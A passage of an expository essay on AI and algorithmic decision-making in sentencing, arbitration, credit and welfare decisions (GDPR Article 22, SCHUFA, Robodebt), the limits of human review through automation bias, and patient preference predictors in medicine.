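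Susienka's complaint would apply even if the machine were perfectly accurate, because it does not depend on a mistake. It therefore differs from the worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The judge's signature may make it clear whom to blame for a mistake, but that would not answer Susienka's complaint.

Another of her arguments fails. She says that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, and that we can learn nothing about an individual from probability. But a judge who takes a defendant's 12 arrests seriously also relies on what she knows about other people with long records, and the arrests are informative. A machine as good as the best judge would also have to respond to whatever was unusual about the defendant.

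Susienka's main argument is compatible with judges using machines. A judge could read a recommendation, think hard about the defendant, and adopt the recommendation as her own judgment. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because judges would be under pressure to agree with the system and save time. She may well be right, and there is evidence that human reviewers defer to machines, but this is a prediction about how judges behave. Judge Horne said that the sentence was his and that COMPAS merely supported it, which would satisfy her requirement.

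Human judges often fail to bear the weight of sentencing someone. A judge who takes forty guilty pleas in a morning can't give much thought to how each sentence will affect the defendant's life. Susienka could reply that this judge is neglecting something she is able to do, and that a defendant can reproach her for it. But then a right to a human decision guarantees the defendant only a judge who might take him seriously. A court that used software for its paperwork, giving each judge an hour with each defendant, might show defendants more respect than one that banned software.

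*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes risk assessments as a potential solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend. Better forecasts can relieve anxiety that comes from ignorance, but Susienka would want some anxiety to remain, because she thinks that a life-changing decision about someone else "ought not leave us cold". A judge who has to impose a long mandatory term on a frightened 19-year-old may start to wonder whether the law is right. Susienka fears that judges and citizens who hand such decisions over will eventually stop asking that question, an objection separate from the wrong to the defendant.

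These arguments do not show that the wrong to the defendant outweighs every other consideration. A man offered six years by a conscientious judge or four by a machine would probably take the four, and if four is the right sentence, it is hard to say he chose badly. The best possible judge would also give him four years, but such a judge may not be available. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best available option.

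### A judge who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason for having human judges: in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A judge who sentences a driver for fleeing the police is bound by the same law, and another judge could one day sentence her for breaking it. A machine is never in that position, however good its decisions are.

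Weizenbaum's case against computer judges did not explain why a machine's lack of a human life should matter even if it decides well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that a defendant is the equal of a human judge under the law, but not of a machine.

In practice, the roles of judge and accused are not very reversible. Few judges run much risk of a charge like Loomis's, and a wealthy one who did face it would have a better lawyer. Some judges could not change places with the accused at all. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London is still the highest court for some Caribbean countries, and its judges, who live in a country without the death penalty, have ruled on appeals by prisoners sentenced to death. In 1993, they held that it would be inhuman to execute two Jamaicans who had spent more than a decade on death row. The prisoners were better off with these judges, even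 though the judges would never face execution themselves. Still, some people in the Caribbean object to a distant court having this power, so the demand for role reversal reflects something that people care about.

Role reversal is therefore a poor guarantee of mercy and works better as an argument about equality. That argument is more persuasive when applied to a whole court system than to a single decision. One foreign judge on a panel doesn't threaten anyone's standing as a citizen, but a country where machines passed every sentence would have a class of judges who were never subject to the law, and the people who own or configure the machines might also be hard to hold legally accountable.

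### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

Legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks we should judge the work itself, regardless of who or what produced it. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest in which expert evaluators compare written opinions by an AI and by human judges without knowing which is which. If the AI's opinions persuade them at least as well as those of an average human judge, he sees no good reason to keep it from judging. One merit of the proposal is that the AI must give reasons, which Loomis never received from COMPAS and which a losing party can challenge on appeal.

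Persuasiveness is a risky standard for language models, which can write a confident argument for almost anything. Evaluators would have to check the authorities an opinion cites as well as the quality of its prose. Careful evaluators could meet this objection, which is about accuracy. The deeper disagreement is over two identical opinions, one written by a judge and the other by a machine. Volokh sees no reason to prefer either, whereas Susienka, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do.

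The value of some statements depends on who makes them. An apology that a friend's assistant wrote and sent without his knowledge has no value, even if he would have written the same thing. The value of a ruling on whether a contract allows late delivery doesn't depend on who makes it, because the firms need an answer and sound reasons for it, and a machine can supply both. A criminal sentence is closer to the apology, because it tells someone, on behalf of a community, that he did wrong, as well as fixing a number of years. Volokh's standard therefore suits contract disputes and many appeals on points of law, but leaves out part of what a sentencing judge does.

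Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines the main grounds for such a right and concludes that none justifies it in general, although Susienka cites Huq among its advocates. Huq considers whether people decide more accurately, whether those affected need to take part and hear reasons, whether machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and whether they harm others. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of reoffending reoffend.

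Huq and Susienka disagree less than they seem to. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, while Susienka claims one only for some high-stakes decisions and leaves the limits to public debate. Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, would protect a defendant well at a bail hearing, where a badly calibrated forecast could keep him in jail needlessly. It would help him less at sentencing, where risk is only one consideration.

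### Whether consent makes the difference

Arbitration seems easier to delegate to AI than sentencing because the parties agree to it. A criminal court has authority over a defendant whether or not he accepts it, whereas an arbitrator has authority only because the parties gave it to her. If they want her to work from an AI's draft, it is hard to see who would be wronged.

But consent covers only what the parties agreed to. In Quebec, a care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed the contract's 90-day deadline. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the cases and legal commentary central to his reasoning did not exist. The Superior Court concluded that AI had invented them. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, report that the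 court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 because the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The court invoked an old maxim, which Sookman (2026) translates as "he who decides must hear", to explain that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator decide.

The maxim is about authority, but the court overturned the award because of its errors. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and the award might have survived if the arbitrator had checked his sources. Suppose an arbitrator confirmed that every citation was real, but adopted a machine's reasoning wholesale without asking whether the argument was right. The parties would still not have had the decision-maker they chose, but a court would find this much harder to detect than an invented case.

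California's SB 574, signed on 30 September 2026, forbids arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) makes no exception for parties who agree, so they can no longer decide for themselves whether to allow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites as background a stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on mistaken AI output. As with the EU's ban on using AI to read emotions at work, legislators were worried about accuracy but wrote a rule that would apply even if the AI made no mistakes.

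It is unclear whether the AAA's tool is legal in California. Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier draft of the bill would prohibit it. The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they make the final decision, but an arbitrator who receives an analysis of every issue and a draft award seems to have delegated part of the process. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with federal law, which generally enforces arbitration agreements on their own terms. Another law professor quoted there, Amy Schmitz, doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had signed, even if both sides had wanted one.

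Consent also doesn't fully explain the difference between arbitration and punishment. Suppose a state lets defendants choose a machine as their judge, and a man chooses it because he believes local judges are prejudiced against people like him. Susienka would not stop him, and his choice answers much of the complaint she makes on his behalf. It doesn't answer her worry about what happens to citizens who stop judging one another, because he can't consent for everybody else. His choice also might not be very free. Loomis pleaded guilty under an agreement that dismissed more serious charges, though the judge could still consider them. A prosecutor could just as easily offer a concession to a defendant who accepts the machine.

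If a state sent small contract disputes between companies to a machine without asking them, and allowed an appeal to a human judge, the companies would want to know how often the machine was wrong and what an appeal would cost. It would be odd for a company to object that nobody had recognised it as a person. The stakes seem to matter at least as much as consent, because a sentence condemns someone and takes away his freedom, while an award between two firms mostly decides who pays.

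The AAA expects its tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, according to Bloomberg Government. Both differences are smaller in those disputes. An employee may have accepted arbitration in a contract she signed on her first day because she needed the job. If her employer later dismisses her for stealing, the arbitrator has to decide whether she is a thief. She would have good reason to want that decision from a person who had listened to her, even if the contract allowed software to make it.

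## Automated decisions on credit and benefits, and the right to human review

A bank can refuse a loan, and a welfare office can demand money back, without any employee looking at the case. The main safeguard in European law is a right to human review. A machine may sometimes decide first, but the person affected can ask a human to look again. This protects people only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong, and experiments give good reason to doubt that reviewers will.

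### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice said the article applies under three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. The automatic refusal of an online credit application meets all three, as does the rejection of a job applicant by software before anyone has read the application.

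The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises the automation must provide its own safeguards, which the CJEU reads as including the same three rights.

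Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention error rates, so a lender needs an exception to fully automate its credit decisions even if its model is perfect. Although this requirement looks like an objection in principle to machine decisions, a lender with an exception may let the machine decide, and a person reviews the decision only afterwards and only if the applicant asks.

The word "solely" is the main problem in Article 22. The article doesn't apply if an employee really takes part in the decision, which gives a bank a reason to have a clerk approve automated decisions without reviewing them. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines of 2018, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. An applicant can't easily find out whether the person who reviewed her case had that authority or competence.

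### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. A woman identified in court as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

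The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which found that banks refused almost all applications from consumers with insufficient scores. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU held that it is one when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It considered the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating a probability.

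The court's most persuasive argument was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. That was for the Wiesbaden court to decide, and it already had serious doubts that German law provided a valid exception.

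Under the SCHUFA judgment, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it rather than on who signs the letter to the applicant. Suppose one bank rejects everyone who scores below 90, while another treats the score as one of ten factors. The same score is a decision at the first bank and perhaps not at the second, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. This is awkward for SCHUFA but seems right, because a score does an applicant no harm until a lender acts on it.

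In February 2025, the same court ruled on how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used the personal data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Eric Loomis received neither this kind of explanation nor this kind of review in Wisconsin.

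### Reforms in London and Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 there, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Parliament made the change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They generally allow significant automated decisions unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation making a significant automated decision must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase means.

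The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that automating a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it. Without that clarification, a bank may struggle to show that automation is necessary when a loan officer could make the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban.

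The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, deleted the Article 22 amendment from an early version of their text, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. Barczentewicz explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that a rewritten amendment was back by May, but it kept the phrase "right not to be subject". The point about contracts had moved to a recital, which can guide judges but does not bind them.

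The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament has yet to agree its own. The package has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree its position in February. The existing Article 22 remains the law until the two sides settle on a final text.

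Whichever version is adopted, the reviewer matters more than the wording. The British rules and the Commission's proposal both make it easier to let a machine decide first, and both rely on the promise that a person will review the decision.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme known as Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office had employers' figures for whole years. The scheme divided a person's pay for the year by 26 and counted the result as their income for every fortnight. If they had declared less while on benefits, they appeared to have been overpaid.

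In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight, because earning $900 above the threshold reduces the benefit by $450. The formula therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed, or $5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

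The formula would have been right if she had earned the same amount all year. It goes wrong for people with casual, seasonal or part-year work, who are the people likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Before Robodebt, officials also compared tax and welfare records, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to ask the recipient to explain the mismatch. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the department could calculate a debt from her average income. A creditor ordinarily has to prove that a debt is owed, but the scheme left the recipient to disprove it. It also let the department increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

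In November 2019, the government conceded in court that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a settlement with the victims in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

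Robodebt averaged people's income using simple division, not artificial intelligence. The average was useful as a hint that a file needed checking, but became harmful when the government used it to decide what people owed. As with Louisiana's parole score, the calculation gained authority without becoming more capable.

The accuracy objection to Robodebt is very strong, because a better formula would have removed most of the false debts. Another objection would apply even if the demands had been correct, because people had no way to check them and the creditor could take the money out of their tax refunds.

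### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some form of human check on government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge.

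One reason human review fails is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in a simulated flight task in 1999 and distinguished two kinds of error. A benefits clerk makes the first kind by approving a wrongful demand because the software recommended it, and the second by missing an obvious mistake because the software didn't flag the file. A clerk can make either error without being lazy, because if the software is right in 98 files out of 100, agreeing with it without reading the file will usually be correct.

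Michigan's unemployment benefit system allows an unusually direct comparison between fraud decisions made with and without human involvement. From 2013 to 2015, the state used software called MiDAS to detect fraud by claimants. The state later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 in which a person had played some part, the Detroit Free Press reported in 2017. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap is not an exact measure of what the staff contributed. Even if the staff accounted for the whole gap, nearly half of the fraud findings they were involved in were still false.

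Human reviewers can fail to correct discrimination by an AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a program that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and they were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Interviews suggested that many put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the program.

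Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study in which 528 people screened job applicants. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates, so they showed no strong prejudice of their own in this task. But when the simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow those scores even though they did not know about the fault. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They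 did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert, so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice from any source.

Unlike participants in most experiments, the Allegheny staff had grounds for an opinion of their own, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the file that the machine has already summarised can't do much more than agree.

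Human review can also increase errors when the machine is already very accurate. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 200 of 1,000 files wrong, the reviewer corrects 100 and introduces 16 new errors, which leaves 116. If it gets only 20 wrong, she corrects 10 and introduces about 20, which leaves about 30. Keeping human review for very accurate machines therefore requires a better reviewer or a reason other than accuracy.

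### Taking the blame

An organisation can benefit from even an ineffective human reviewer, because the reviewer can take the blame for the system's errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot disengaged and left the pilots in control of an aircraft they no longer understood.

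A benefits clerk with four minutes for each file is in a similar position. When she approves the software's false finding of fraud and a newspaper reports it, the agency says that a trained officer made the decision. That is formally true, but the people who bought the software, set its threshold and allowed four minutes per file, none of whom are named on the decision letter, made choices that mattered more.

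Putting a clerk in the process provides someone to hold accountable, but she may be the wrong person. Disciplining her also does little for the claimant, because it doesn't change the threshold used to decide the claim. This weakens the argument that machines should not decide because a computer cannot be held accountable.

### What a reviewer needs

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes control over an AI system as requiring that people understand it, have enough time to make an informed choice, and can reject or alter its output. Meeting these conditions can be expensive. If the Australian department running Robodebt had spent 20 minutes checking each of 20,000 cases a week, it would have needed about 180 full-time staff for those checks alone. Much of the scheme's intended saving came from not employing them.

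A reviewer who has time but no information can do little. Someone reviewing OQ's loan would need to know what SCHUFA's score was based on and whether OQ disputed any of it, and she should have evidence that did not come from SCHUFA. It would also help if she formed a provisional view before seeing the score, so that she could compare the two. Showing her the recommendation first, in red, would encourage her to agree with it.

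A competent reviewer knows the subject and how the machine tends to fail. Training in AI may not be enough. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and gave half of them chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Although they were free to ignore the chatbot, those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, but most people who review loans or benefits have far less training than doctors and may be misled just as easily.

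Finally, the reviewer must be free to overrule the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw digital rights group, reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. A clerk has to justify overruling the software but usually doesn't have to justify agreeing with it. An employer could correct this imbalance by asking for a one-sentence reason in both cases and not counting overrides against the clerk.

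A reviewer's ability to catch errors can be measured. Airport security systems project images of fictional weapons onto the X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A bank or benefits agency could similarly mix files with known errors into a reviewer's caseload and publish how many she catches. AI companies could use the same test for employees who approve actions proposed by AI agents. An agency that has never run such a test doesn't know whether its human oversight works, and has little justification for presenting it to the public as a safeguard.

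### Testing and contesting instead

If nominal review protects so few people, an agency might do better to drop it and spend the money elsewhere. Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Aziz Huq's preference for a well-calibrated machine decision over a human one also supports relying less on individual reviewers.

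This reply is persuasive for decisions made in bulk. Australia's department had old files in which staff had obtained the real payslips. If it had run the averaging formula on 500 of them, it would have seen false debts before it sent any letters. A clerk glancing at one file at a time could not have learned as much. Similarly, ten well-trained reviewers who spend an hour on each disputed case will probably correct more injustice than ten clerks who spend two minutes on every case.

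When human review happens only on appeal, reviewers see only the cases that people dispute. Many people who were sent Robodebt letters paid or did not reply. Some had moved and never saw the letter, and others assumed that the government must be right. Appealing is hardest for people who are ill, busy or bad with paperwork, and a benefits agency deals with many of them. So a right to contest a debt cannot replace the agency's duty to prove it. The agency should have evidence of the debt before it demands the money, and should not collect while a dispute is open.

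A successful appeal must also lead to a change in the rule that caused the error. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few people learned of them, and the letters continued for another two years. Each of those claimants had the review that Article 22 requires, by a competent person who could overturn the decision. The royal commission later recommended that people affected by automated decisions get a plain explanation and a clear route to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms.

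With those protections in place, the case against letting machines decide who gets credit depends mostly on how accurate they are. If a model predicted repayment as well as the best loan officer and the bank explained each refusal, an applicant would lose little by never dealing with a person. She might still object to the factors the model uses, such as her postcode, but a loan officer could use those too, and a legislature can forbid both from doing so.

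Benefits are different because a claimant may accept that the calculation is correct and still have reason to ask for an exception. Australian law lets officials waive a welfare debt in special circumstances. For instance, a woman may have been overpaid while a violent partner controlled her bank account and took the money. An accurate formula would still show that she owes it, so she needs someone with the authority to waive the debt.

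## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

When a patient is too ill to decide about her treatment and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask her relatives what she would have wanted. Relatives are often wrong, and researchers have proposed software that might do better. Because the decision belongs to the patient, unlike a prison sentence, which a court decides, there is an unusually good case for using whatever predicts her wishes best. Whether her family should still decide depends on whether they have any claim to do so apart from knowing her well.

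*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but her brain had gone without oxygen for too long. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had no advance directive, a document that records what treatment someone wants if they lose the ability to decide. Her husband and her parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

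Under the usual standard, *substituted judgment*, the surrogate (whoever decides on the patient's behalf) should choose what the patient would choose if she could. If nobody can tell what that is, the surrogate decides by the patient's best interests instead. But these are often unclear too, because they depend on how she would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

### How often relatives are right

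*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers had asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and had separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, nor were surrogates more accurate if they had already discussed the patient's wishes.

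Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and even a high score can mean little when most patients would make the same choice. In a study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates were right in 96% of cases, but only because almost everyone wanted the drug. They identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

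### Two kinds of predictor

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It used no information about the individual patient, and was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of cases in the same scenarios, which were easier to predict than average.

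*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes how to build a more refined version, the *patient preference predictor*. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. Some would cover their age, religion, health, attitudes to death and experience of hospitals. Others would present treatment choices that varied in how impaired the patient was, how burdensome the treatment would be, and how likely and long-lasting each outcome was. A statistical model would link people's characteristics to their choices. If a 57-year-old woman with a college education was unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of recovery, her doctors could enter these facts and learn what she would most likely prefer. Rid and Wendler would consult the predictor only when a patient's wishes and best interests were both unclear.

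Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, a large language model trained further on material about one person. This could include her emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions, and ideally answers she had given to medical questions while she was well. Developers could train the model on her health records more times than on her shopping history, to give the records more weight. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision (including how far to involve her family), and how strongly she would feel about each. For S, it might predict that she would want the feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

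Nobody can check such a prediction against what S would have chosen. Researchers can, however, ask healthy people what they would choose in hypothetical cases, withhold the answers from the model, and compare how accurately the model and the people's relatives predict them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) also suggests studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. These tests are imperfect because people may choose differently in a real emergency and a serious illness can change what they value. But the same problems affect tests of relatives, so comparing the two can still be fair.

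### What researchers have built

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first predictor to use machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in health records, and the third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

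That result is less impressive than it sounds. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which draws on the same survey programme, found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults wanted CPR. If Starke's sample was similar, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time.

Only 9.3% of the respondents in the CPR study knew the chance that a 70-year-old would survive CPR outside a hospital, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A model trained on their answers could therefore predict a patient's answer perfectly and still lead to a choice based on a mistake. Earp and colleagues now accept that a predictor should aim at treatment that fits the patient's values, which may differ from what she would have said. A patient's terror of needles, for example, should not rule out a drip once she is unconscious.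 This is a better aim, but it makes accuracy harder to measure, because surveys record what people say.

Language models have achieved similar scores. Tina Cheng and colleagues report in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing samples of their other answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may predict more accurately from the same answers.

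In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) tested a personal AI agent for advance care planning. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told the agent what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing about CPR. Each time, they recorded their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it.

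Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. It matched their original choice in only 56 cases (75%). The nine changes of mind may show that the agent helped people think, or only that it was persuasive. Either way, they weren't correct predictions, and an unconscious patient can't be persuaded or object.

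Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. According to Earp and colleagues, the simulations matched people's answers to a survey of social attitudes about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a medical version by April 2026.

### When the predictor beats the daughter

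Suppose researchers succeed in building a predictor that is right for 80% of patients, while the patients' daughters are right for 68%. Irene, who is 74, has pneumonia after a severe stroke and will die without a ventilator. Her daughter thinks Irene would want one, but the prediction is that she would refuse.

Among 1,000 patients like Irene, following the daughters would lead to 320 wrong decisions and following the predictor to 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, the daughter and the predictor agree in 608 cases and are right in 544 of them, or about nine in ten. They disagree in the other 392, and the predictor is right in 256 of those. On these figures alone, Irene's doctors should not put her on the ventilator.

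But the doctors can also ask the daughter why she disagrees. Suppose that in 100 of the 392 disagreements, the daughter remembers something definite, such as what her mother said after visiting a friend on a ventilator, and that 80 of these daughters are right. The other 292 are mostly guessing, and only 56 of them are right. If the doctors followed the daughters who have definite evidence, and the predictor in all other disagreements, the number of wrong decisions would fall from 200 to 140. These figures may be too hopeful, since the 2006 review found that earlier discussions with the patient did not make surrogates more accurate. But if some daughters do have good evidence, somebody has to listen to them to find out which ones.

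### Whose decision it is

People usually justify letting Irene's daughter decide for her by saying that the daughter knows her best. If that is the whole justification, it fails once something else predicts Irene's wishes better. Estlund's point that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss does little to support the daughter's authority, because Irene is the boss here, and respecting her seems to require using the more accurate prediction. Anyone who would follow the daughter in every such case has to explain why 120 more patients in every thousand should get a decision they would not have wanted.

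One reply is that a prediction is not a choice. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares predictors based on population data to a familiar puzzle about legal proof. If 80% of the people in a stadium climbed the fence instead of paying, any given spectator probably didn't pay, but most of us would not fine him on that basis alone. Similarly, the fact that most women like Irene refuse ventilators seems the wrong kind of reason to withhold one from her.

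A personalised predictor partly answers this objection. It might find an email in which Irene wrote, after a friend's stroke, that she would never want to live like that. The email is evidence about Irene herself, but it is not a refusal of this ventilator, and neither is a prediction that she would refuse it, however certain.

However, the daughter's guess isn't Irene's choice either, so this objection gives no reason to prefer the daughter. It is a reason to ask people while they can still answer, and Funer and Hempeler (2026) want more investment in digital tools that help with this. Earp and colleagues discuss having a predictor draft an advance directive, which the person would correct and approve while she is well, turning the prediction into her choice. But decades of campaigning for advance directives have had limited success, and many patients will still arrive in hospital without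 one.

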